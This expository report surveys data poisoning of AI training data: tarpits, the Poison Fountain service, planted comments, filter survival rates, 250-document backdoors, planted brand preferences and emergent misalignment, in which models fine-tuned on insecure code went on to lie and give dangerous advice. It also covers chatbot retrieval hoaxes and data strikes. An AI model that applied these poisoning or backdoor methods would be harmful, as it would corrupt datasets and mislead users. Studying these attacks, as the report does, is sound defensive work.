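The filters caught most of the gibberish from Nepenthes and Iocaine, but FineWeb's kept 69.1% of the archived pages of gibberish from the blogger's home-made tarpit, and C4's kept 63.6%.

One Nepenthes page is known to have reached FineWeb, a finished dataset that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the monthly crawls that went into FineWeb. Those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and the researchers found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. The page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and its timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second. In their rebuilt pipeline, 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages survived, so they would expect about one of the 36 to reach FineWeb.

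They could not do the same for Poison Fountain, because FineWeb's crawls stop in June 2025, months before the service started, but the capture figures give an idea of the scale. Only four of its 14 archived documents were text, so few that weak filters make little difference. At the survival rates in the table, about two of the four would get through C4's filters, and probably none or one through FineWeb's.

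All ten archived code documents passed the StarCoder2 pipeline, but that pipeline takes its files from code repositories, not web pages. Poison Fountain code on a blog would not enter a dataset that way unless someone uploaded it to a repository. A tool called Slopinator automatically wraps the faulty code in new projects and uploads them to GitHub. This goes well beyond poisoning one's own site, because programmers looking for code to reuse may also find it.

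The study has other limits. The team tested public pipelines but no company's private ones. They trained no models, so they measured what gets into datasets but not how it affects models trained on them. Most of the tool output dates from 2026, and the tools change quickly.

### Poison in other people's comment sections

Someone without a website can still try to get text into training data by posting it on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work for comments. They break the chance that a planted comment ends up in a dataset into three stages:

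$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

The first factor is the chance that a page has a comment section. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. The second factor is the chance that a planted comment survives text extraction. To measure this, they replaced real comments in their own copies of the pages with planted ones averaging about 37 words, then extracted the text. The planted comment survived 71.9% of the time.

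The third factor covers curation. The team used the filters for Dolma 3, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Rules of thumb let through 28.8% of the pages, language checks 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left after that, for a combined 5.5%. The whole calculation is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison makes the threat sound larger than it is. An attacker would have to comment on every eligible page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and would add only a couple of sentences to each, whereas a Wikipedia article is all Wikipedia.

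More usefully, the paper also calculates that an attacker who wants $n$ poisoned pages in the dataset must try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is the chance of inclusion. For 250 pages, which was enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments, that means about 190,000 attempts. But this assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and most pages don't accept comments. An attacker who tried only pages that do would need about 6,300 attempts, which spam software could easily make.

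Both numbers are based on the assumption that the comment appears and stays up. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, for ethical reasons, and their scan could not detect every defence against spam. However, they successfully posted to their own test copies of WordPress, the most common platform, using its default settings. Moderators and log-in requirements, both of which the researchers recommend, would lower the success rate on real sites.

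For a creator who poisons her own site, the first factor is 1 because she can publish what she likes there. After that, her pages face the same obstacles as anyone else's. She has less reach than a comment spammer, who can spread text over thousands of unrelated sites. A developer can exclude her one site with a single blocklist entry. This difference gives a legislature a reason to treat the two differently even if their false text is identical.

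Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense, but left the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact. Plausible errors are therefore, again, more likely than gibberish to reach the training set.

### Why the filters miss errors, and what could catch them

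A program can detect menus, spam and duplicates from their form by counting words and symbols or comparing pages, which takes little computation. A false sentence has the same form as a true one, so the program would need the relevant fact to tell them apart. To find a logic error in code, it would need to determine what the code is supposed to do.

Adding a learned quality score still lets poisoned text through. DCLM's classifier, tested on its own, rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Such a classifier scores text that imitates well-organised documentation higher than the average web page. Zhang and colleagues also tested three poisoning attacks from earlier research that are known to change models' behaviour. The filters accepted the poisoned documents about as often as clean versions of the same documents, and the rates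 differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models could screen the documents for errors, giving six models the same instructions as the human auditors. The best, Kimi-K2, agreed with the human verdict 80% of the time. Its agreement score was 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human auditors on the same scale. The models were better at spotting invented facts and functions than at finding broken logic or misuse of a real function, which requires following a whole document.

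The reported figures imply that Kimi-K2 missed about a fifth of the defective documents and wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the sound ones. It would be a helpful filter for Poison Fountain output, where most documents are defective, but nearly everything it removed from a web crawl would be sound, because hardly any documents there are defective. Existing models stronger than these six would surely make fewer mistakes, but a developer would have to pay for them to read billions of pages. Reviewing code is more promising, because software can run a program and check what it does.

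The other remedy is to check each document's provenance, meaning where it came from. All three sources that Common Crawl captured had been disclosed on Reddit, so a developer who read the posts could have excluded them by name, however convincing their pages were. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page over time to see what strangers have added. Some of these measures would also discard useful material, since honest people write comments too.

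A blocklist won't stop a website that passes on Poison Fountain's documents under its own name. Developers can't easily search for the poison itself either. No defect that the auditors confirmed appeared in more than one of the 2,000 documents they collected, so a list of known errors would catch almost nothing new.

A blogger who poisons her site may be satisfied if an AI company blocklists it, because that keeps her writing out of the training data. An artist may feel the same way if a company discards her Nightshade image. Poison Fountain's operators want to damage models, so they would consider being blocklisted a defeat.

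### What is known about private filters

The companies say little about their defences. Ars Technica asked several about tarpits in January 2025, and only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson said the company knew of efforts to disrupt crawlers and designed its systems to be resilient. Laxmi Korada, a director at Microsoft, reported in May 2024 that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures against poisoning. He singled out OpenAI as vigilant but still called poisoning a serious threat. Aaron said only OpenAI's crawler escaped Nepenthes, which is consistent with both accounts. His statement is more persuasive than OpenAI's own assurance because he had no reason to flatter the company.

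Jürgen Geuter, a computer scientist who sympathises with the tarpit makers, told Ars Technica that AI companies can probably detect gibberish and drop it. Nathan VanHoudnos, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the companies might not bother to fight tarpits, because crawling is fairly cheap and they have more valuable things to protect.

All of these statements predate Poison Fountain, and those about tarpits concern endless mazes and nonsense text. A company could be very good at filtering out nonsense and still keep a well-formed program with two branches swapped. To find out whether this happens, legislators could ask companies to run a sample of such code through their filters and report how much gets through.

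## What poison does to models and the people who use them

Poison that gets past a developer's filters can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. It can also make the model repeat a false claim or write worse code. Researchers have produced all of these effects in the laboratory, mostly in small models and with poison they made themselves. False pages can also mislead a chatbot that retrieves them, even if it was never trained on them.

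### Backdoors and the number 250

Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in every model they tested, regardless of how much clean text was in its training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They trained bigger models on proportionally more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest.

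The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The aim was a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

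Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $N$ tokens, and $p$ is its probability given the tokens before it. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as a series of random draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the additional clean text did not dilute the poison's effect.

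The poisoned models wrote coherent text whenever the trigger was absent, so someone who never typed the trigger would not have noticed anything. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells business readers that fewer than 300 poisoned files are enough to mislead a language model. A campaigner could easily misread this to mean that 250 bad web pages will make a chatbot worse for everyone.

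The number probably stayed constant because the clean text contained almost nothing to counteract the poison. A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing, whereas a false claim about vaccines is counteracted by everything else the model reads about vaccines. The Nightshade results fit this explanation, since poisoning a common word such as "dog" took more images when there were more clean ones. The 250 documents also all taught the model the same thing, while each Poison Fountain document contains different errors.

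Souly and colleagues also planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made a finished chat model comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack used fine-tuning data, which a website owner normally cannot supply. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws.

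Anthropic mentions one possible use of a backdoor that comes close to protective poisoning. Someone could put a trigger on particular websites so that models produce gibberish when they retrieve pages from them. A blogger who managed this would stop chatbots from summarising her site without affecting their other answers, unless somebody copied the trigger elsewhere. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so nobody knows if it would.

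### False beliefs

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published experiments on planted comments, including tests of later training. The comments praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The team trained models of five sizes and repeated the same 40 short passages until the passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training text.

They then took 20 passages that the model had not seen and swapped the company names in each. They counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the promoted company. Unpoisoned models did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after further training on clean chat and safety examples.

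| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after the clean training, and the largest kept about 14%. In the largest model, using a hundred times more poison made almost no difference to how much remained. These figures come from comments laid out like a chat with an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels so that the comments read like ordinary prose, as a creator's page would, the clean training eliminated the effect in the largest model.

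For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. A similar amount of poison produced a dramatic backdoor in Souly's experiment and an 11-point shift in brand preference in the other, most of which then disappeared. The comparison is a little unfair, because Souly's models did not go through the later training.

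These results are hard to extrapolate to commercial models. At the lowest dose, the effect before the clean training grew with model size, but the bigger models were also trained on more copies of the poison because their training sets were bigger, so either model size or the number of copies could explain the growth. The question of which company is better also has no settled answer, and it may be harder to make a model get a well-documented fact wrong.

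For *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training existing models on text that repeated plausible falsehoods, as a developer might do by accident when updating a model with recent web pages. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones without becoming any less certain, so a user who got one of the wrong answers would have had no hint that it was wrong.

False claims from a model are most worrying in medicine. In a *Nature Medicine* study from January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical articles to the Pile, a public training dataset. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles cost five dollars to generate, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

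NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the researchers worked, reports that the standard tests for medical language models did not detect the poisoned ones. That failure may matter more than the size of the increase, because a developer who relied on those tests would have released the model. However, Alber and colleagues simulated an attacker who floods a training set with false claims about one medical topic, which no artist's tool does. Poison Fountain is closer to that attack, since 41.8% of the text documents that Zhang and colleagues audited stated an invented fact. Most of its text, though, imitates technical documentation.

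### Faulty code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning chat models on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without a warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

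According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Later work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning push a model towards the same internal pattern of general misbehaviour. That pattern seems to be more stable than a narrow rule such as "write insecure code", and to fit the training examples better.

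Dubiński and colleagues replicated the effect and tested whether clean data prevents it by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. In standard tests, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still misbehaved sometimes.

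An experiment with recipes gave a similar result. GPT-4o was trained on a mixture in which every fish recipe, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Clean data had confined the misbehaviour to situations that resembled the bad examples. With insecure code, those situations would be programming tasks, so programmers would be the most exposed.

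Dubiński and colleagues think poison scattered through ordinary training data could have the same hidden effect, though they call their setup small-scale and artificial. Broken code on a blog would probably have a much weaker effect, if any.

In the fine-tuning examples, an assistant harms someone who asked for help, so the model may be learning how an assistant behaves. The original study's teaching examples support this, because the user wanted flawed code and training on them had no broad effect. Dubiński and colleagues later found some misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 after similar training, but only when the prompt resembled the training examples. A program on a web page doesn't show an assistant harming anyone. Also, the most common fault in Poison Fountain's code is broken logic, which looks more like incompetence than malice.

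The amounts of poison are very different too. Five percent of the 443 million FineWeb documents that Zhang and colleagues searched would be about 22 million documents, whereas Common Crawl had archived ten Poison Fountain code files. The number of poisoned files might matter more than their share of the training data, as it did for Souly's backdoors, but ten would still be very few.

If scattered insecure code were enough to cause emergent misalignment, accidental bugs should have caused it already. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, points out that C programs on the web overwhelmingly lack a basic safety check when they reserve memory. Developers have been training models on such code for years.

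The more realistic harm is that models trained on faulty code write faulty code. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia, 2025) compares a model trained on a full set of code with one trained on a version without detectable security flaws. The second model produced fewer security problems, and its code worked about as well. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on training data for code, lists ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. One found that Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, reproduced flawed patterns more often than corrected ones.

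Poison Fountain's method can work in principle. An insider quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) claims that Poison Fountain's logic errors can damage the models that learn from them. But public code already contains an enormous number of accidental errors, so a few more faulty files are unlikely to make a measurable difference. Slopinator, which uploads whole projects of broken code, could add much more if many people used it.

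### False pages that chatbots look up

*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Trump had caught rabies from Vice President JD Vance and that Vance had also died of it. Vance's supposed death from rabies was a running joke on r/poisonai. Dellinger blames both the subreddit's campaign and the AI tool, which combined several sources badly.

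Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, wrote the hot-dog hoax that Schneier reported. He based his ranking on a "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" that never took place. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the hoax, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots' answers sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

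Germain had chosen an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that practically nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page could dominate the results. A lack of competing pages can't explain the DuckDuckGo answer, because countless pages contradict the claim that the US president is dead. An answer can therefore be wrong even when many accurate pages exist.

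Claude's resistance suggests that how a company builds its product matters. Writing about a retrieval error can also correct it. On the day Schneier posted about the hoax, a reader commented that the chatbot Grok was already describing Germain's article as a deliberate fake.

Coding assistants read pages and files in a similar way. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested whether these assistants copy flaws from what they read, using 200 functions with known security holes. Before writing code, some models saw the flawed version of a function and others saw the repaired one. Across six models, the flawed example made a difference of only 1.0% to 5.5%, which could have been chance. Showing a model one bad example therefore seems to do little harm, at least for known flaws in code.

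*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for medical tools that look up documents, attacks during use are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. It mainly discusses web pages or clinical notes that contain hidden instructions for the model. This attack differs from a creator's false page, but either can reach users without the model being trained on it. A legislator who wants to protect patients in the near future should probably worry more about the documents a model retrieves than about its pretraining data.

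### How long poison lasts and what removal costs

Continued training on clean data weakens some poison. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then resumed training on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more persistent effect when they fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Even after 10,000 examples, a model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code. A developer who cleans up a model this way can't rely on standard tests to show that the poison is gone.

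The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned documents and retrain the model from scratch. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' experiments took about nine hours to train on four machines, so they could easily repeat the training. Commercial models take far more computing, and their developers don't publish what it costs to find and remove poison.

Checking a model's output can be much cheaper. Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the Alber team, and his colleagues built a system that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, and NYU Langone says it runs on ordinary consumer hardware. However, it only works in fields where someone has already compiled the facts.

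*Broken by Default* found that telling models to write secure code improved the results by only 4 percentage points on average. But when five models reviewed their own flawed code, they found 70 of 89 problems. Such a review would help against both accidental flaws and those caused by poison.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Artists who use Glaze have the same disadvantage against forgers. But moving second helps developers only if they inspect their data and can afford to retrain if they find poison after training.

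### Who bears the cost

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns in its headline of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The experiments support part of this warning, because poisoners have little control over who ends up with a damaged model. But the damage outside the laboratory has so far been mostly embarrassment.

Users had no say in how a company collected its training data, and they can't inspect that data. A false answer can hurt them more when it is harder to check. Anyone can find out in seconds whether the president is alive. A programmer may not notice a security hole, because vulnerable code can compile and run correctly, and the people who later use the program never see the code. A patient may likewise not notice that a plausible answer about a vaccine is false.

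Small developers have weaker defences than large ones. They are more likely to rely on public datasets and public filters, which Zhang and colleagues found let most of Poison Fountain's code through. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the smallest models also kept the largest share of the planted preference after clean training. (Even the largest of their models was tiny by commercial standards, so this pattern may not hold among the models that small companies actually use.)

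Publishing a dataset's sources and filters, as was done for FineWeb and Dolma, adds to the risk because outsiders can test in advance whether a poisoned page will get through. Graf and colleagues also consider developers of models in less widely used languages especially exposed. There is less text in those languages, so the same number of false pages makes up a larger share of it.

Creators have reason to object to these developers too, because an open model can be trained on an illustrator's pictures without permission just as a commercial one can, and forgers can use it more freely. But each poisoned page will probably hurt smaller competitors more than the largest companies, which matters to any legislator who hopes that poison will restrain those companies.

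Researchers who use public archives are more plausibly bystanders, since many of them are not building a chatbot. The harm to them is tiny for now, because the one page of Nepenthes gibberish known to be in FineWeb will not distort anyone's results. If tarpits and poisoning services became common, researchers would have to check where their documents came from, and a university team has less money for this than an AI company.

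Large companies can afford to screen data, buy licensed text and retrain, and they can pass some of the expense on to customers. The DuckDuckGo case shows how easily poison can harm another company instead. DuckDuckGo's assistant ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, but the headlines named DuckDuckGo. The campaign against AI embarrassed one of the few search companies that offer a way to avoid it. Dellinger notes that earlier that month DuckDuckGo had launched a browser extension for people who want to search without AI.

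Nobody has publicly traced an injury to poison that creators put in their own work. The best-documented case of poison reaching the public is the false answer about Trump, which came from joke posts on Reddit through retrieval. There is no record of it hurting anyone. The medical study and the backdoor experiments show what could happen, but the researchers trained those models themselves.

The lack of documented injuries is only weak evidence that poison is harmless, because an injury would be very hard to trace. Investigators can't search a dataset for copies of a known Poison Fountain document, because the text keeps changing. Researchers are still testing whether they can trace a model's harmful answers to particular training examples, the subject of *Follow the Gradient*. The DuckDuckGo error was easier to explain because the answer cited the fake article, whereas a false answer that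 comes from a model's weights may not cite a source.

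## How much withheld or altered data costs a developer

Creators might poison or withhold their work to bargain with AI companies. Either tactic needs to have a noticeable effect on a company's products or a rival's. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) theorizes that a group can use its leverage by harming a company's technology, helping a competitor's, or threatening to do either.

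In this theory, people can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), redirect it to a competitor, or alter it. The theory calls all altering "data poisoning", which covers more than changes to one's own published work. For example, someone who hates pop might leave a pop playlist running in an empty room, so that a music service recommends pop to people with similar tastes. Vincent and colleagues rate the options roughly like this:

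| Action | Barriers to taking part | Legal and ethical problems | Effect of a small group | Effect of a large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Moderate | Lower | Small | Can be huge |
| Redirecting to a competitor | Lower | Moderate | Can be large | Large, with diminishing returns |
| Altering | Higher | Higher | Can be huge, unless the company notices | Could make a dataset unusable |

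Altering data has become easier since then. In 2020 it often took skills that mainly researchers and technologists had, and a platform that supplied people with ready-made poisoned data was only hypothetical in the paper. Poison Fountain now does roughly that for website owners.

A company that deletes someone's data can keep using a model already trained on it unless a regulator intervenes. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

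### Simulated strikes against recommender systems

The early experiments concern recommender systems, which suggest films or products to people. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) used two public collections of film ratings from the website MovieLens, one with a million ratings by about 6,000 people and the other with 20 million ratings. The researchers removed the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system and checked how well it picked out films that people had liked. If a user had liked 30 of the films in the test, for example, they counted how many of those 30 were in the system's top 30 for her.

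A study of film recommendations compared two kinds of protest. Strikers deleted their data but kept using the system, which then ranked films for them by average rating. Boycotters left altogether, so the system could no longer recommend them any films they liked. With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, and a boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%. Losing customers hurt the company far more than losing data. That favours campaigns like QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI that claimed 1.5 million participants in 2026, over a pure data strike.

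The strike lowered the score by only 0.7 points, but that was half the benefit of personalisation, since a system with no personal data scored just 1.4 points below the best result. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's performance to that of an algorithm from 1999. Small differences in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money. The researchers note that personalisation accounted for about $1 billion in revenue at Netflix.

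On the larger dataset, a 30% strike removed only 37% of the benefit, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. People who had not joined the strike lost 25.4% of the benefit on the smaller dataset but just 4.2% on the larger one. The 4.2% is more relevant to creators, because an illustrator who withholds her pictures from an image generator probably isn't one of its customers, so she can only hurt the company by making the model worse for other people. The number of strikers needed is also a problem. According to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, 30% of Netflix's subscribers would have been about 55 million people.

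Strikes by people with similar tastes had more concentrated effects. When half the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the other women lost 0.38% of their hits and everyone else lost 0.09%. When users under 18 went on strike, the effect on their own group was nine times as large as on others. These losses are tiny, and the pattern was not consistent across groups, but it makes sense that data is harder to replace when it comes from people who are unlike a system's other users.

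### Giving data to a competitor

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated the opposite of a strike. A large company had a full dataset, and some of its users gave copies of their data to a small competitor. The researchers tried this with two recommender systems, an image classifier and a filter for toxic comments. They measured how far the small company caught up:

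$$\frac{\text{small company's performance}-\text{baseline}}{\text{large company's performance}-\text{baseline}}$$

The baseline was a system with almost no data, or a very simple method. Starting from that baseline, contributions from 5% of users closed at least half of the small company's gap with the large company on all four tasks, and contributions from 20% closed at least 80% of it. Also deleting the same data from the large company's dataset made little difference, narrowing the gap by at most another 5 percentage points when 30% of users took part.

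The strike and the gift have such different effects because each further batch of data improves a model less than the one before. The small company therefore gains a lot from data that the large one could lose with little effect.

These models were small and quick to train. Vincent and Hecht say a model such as GPT-3 may be too expensive to study this way. A real competitor would also need computing power and customers, as well as data. Many artists would not want to help any AI company, but those who object only to unlicensed training could give their work to a developer that asks permission. This wouldn't stop the large company from using its own copies of the work.

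### Diminishing returns in language models

The same pattern holds for language models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind divided a model's prediction error into three parts. One part is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Another shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the last shrinks as the amount of training text, $D$, grows. They estimated that this last part falls in proportion to $D^{-0.28}$. If creators withdraw a share $s$ of the text, the part of the error that depends on data therefore changes by this factor:

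$$\frac{\text{error after}}{\text{error before}}=(1-s)^{-0.28}$$

Losing 10% of the data multiplies this part of the error by $0.9^{-0.28}\approx 1.03$, a rise of about 3%. Losing half multiplies it by $0.5^{-0.28}\approx 1.21$, a rise of about 21%. The model's total error rises by less, since the other two parts stay the same. For small shares, the rise is roughly 0.28 times the share withdrawn, so a group that supplies one page in a million can raise this part by about 0.00003%.

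The calculation assumes that the withdrawn text is typical of the whole dataset. If publishers withheld well-edited books, the model would suffer more than the formula predicts, while removing spam might improve it.

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured the exponent on the models and training methods of their time. Developers have since learned to get more out of the same text. If a model trained with a new method learns as much from one page as an older model learned from two, the new method makes up for the loss of half the data. The company would still be behind a rival that had the same method and all the data, but that setback would be easier to bear than a permanent loss. Synthetic data, which is text that models write for use in training, can replace some of what strikers withdraw, at least on subjects that existing models handle well. Both developments probably make a strike over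 ordinary web text less harmful to a developer now than the 2022 formula suggests.

### How a small group can steer a model

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) analysed what a group can achieve when its members alter their data together, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their model, a company trains a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) on data from many people. Group members add the same signal to their items, such as an unusual character in a text, and give all those items the same label. They want the classifier to assign that label to anything that carries the signal.

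The success rate $S$ is the chance that this happens when someone adds the signal to a randomly chosen item. For a classifier that learns its training data perfectly, it has a guaranteed minimum:

$$S \ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\xi$ is the share of everyone else's data that already carries the signal. $\Delta$ measures how strongly that other data favours a different label, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The general formula has extra terms for classifiers that learn imperfectly.

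Suppose the dataset has a million items and the group supplies 1,000 of them, so $\alpha$ is 0.001. The signal appears in one in 10,000 of the other items, and those items all have a different label, so $\Delta$ is 1. Then

$$S \ge 1-\frac{0.999}{0.001}\times 0.0001\times 1\approx 0.90$$

and the group is sure of at least 90% success. If the signal appeared in one in 1,000 of the other items, the guarantee would drop to 0.1%.

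In the 90% case, about 100 items outside the group carry the signal, compared with the group's 1,000. In the 0.1% case, about 1,000 outside items carry it. The rest of the dataset has no influence, however large it is, which is why a distinctive signal matters so much.

If nobody else uses the signal, the formula guarantees complete success to a group of any size. This fits the experiments in which 250 documents planted a backdoor, though the signal still has to appear in the training data often enough for a real model to learn it.

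Hardt and colleagues concluded that groups "of exceedingly small fractional size" can exert significant control over a company's algorithm. Their experiments with language models and freelancers' résumés supported the theory, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) reports that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

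Much of this research is about groups that want a better result for themselves, not to damage anything. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions studies of how to get lesser-known musicians more exposure on streaming services and how to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. A rule against "coordinated manipulation of training data" could also apply to fans who reorder their playlists to help a singer.

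### Mistakes and rival groups

The original theory assumes that every member follows the instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some members get them wrong. They trained a small language model on 20,000 résumés to predict suitable careers. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words, so that the model would classify any résumé with that pattern as a software developer's.

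When 0.5% of the résumés (about 100) carried the signal correctly, the attack worked nearly every time. As more members used both the wrong character and the wrong label, the success rate fell below 60%. A group of about 50 with 10% making mistakes did better than the group of 100 with 40% making mistakes, even though it had only about 45 correct résumés to the larger group's 60. The faulty résumés must therefore have lowered the success rate. Mistakes in the character alone mattered much less once the group made up at least 0.5% of the data.

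The attack also needed many more people when they could change the résumé's text but not its label. Someone who publishes a picture with her own caption controls both the picture and its label, but she may not control the label if she uploads the picture to a site with fixed categories.

Separate groups can weaken each other's efforts. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan and colleagues found that when two groups used the same signal for different labels, both did much worse. In some cases this happened even when the groups used different characters, perhaps because the model treated the characters as similar. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues extended the formula to any number of groups by subtracting a penalty that grows when other groups' data overlaps with a group's signal and targets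 a different label.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), by largely the same team, works out what this means for groups of equal size. If they all use the same signal for the same label, their shares of the data add up as if they were one large group. If their signals are unrelated, each group has only the effect of its own share. If they use the same signal for different labels, they destroy each other's guarantees. In simulations with four groups that together held 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success was 97% when the groups were of similar size and all wanted the same label, but almost zero when each wanted a different one. The team also trained classifiers on edited US Census data, and the groups' measured success matched or beat the guaranteed minimum in all 30 tests.

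These results are about classifiers, so they apply only loosely to chatbots and image generators, but they suggest why today's poisoning may be less effective than you would expect from how often the tools are downloaded. Nightshade users who choose different concepts don't strengthen one another's attacks, nor do websites that pass on Poison Fountain's varied errors.

People who only want a model to be wrong don't have to agree on the same wrong answer. But the 2026 paper also shows why it is harder to stop a classifier from learning something than to teach it something new. A group can plant a rare signal with almost no competition from other data. To erase a common association, such as an image model's link between the word "dog" and ordinary pictures of dogs, the group has to outweigh everyone else's data.

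### Altering compared with withholding

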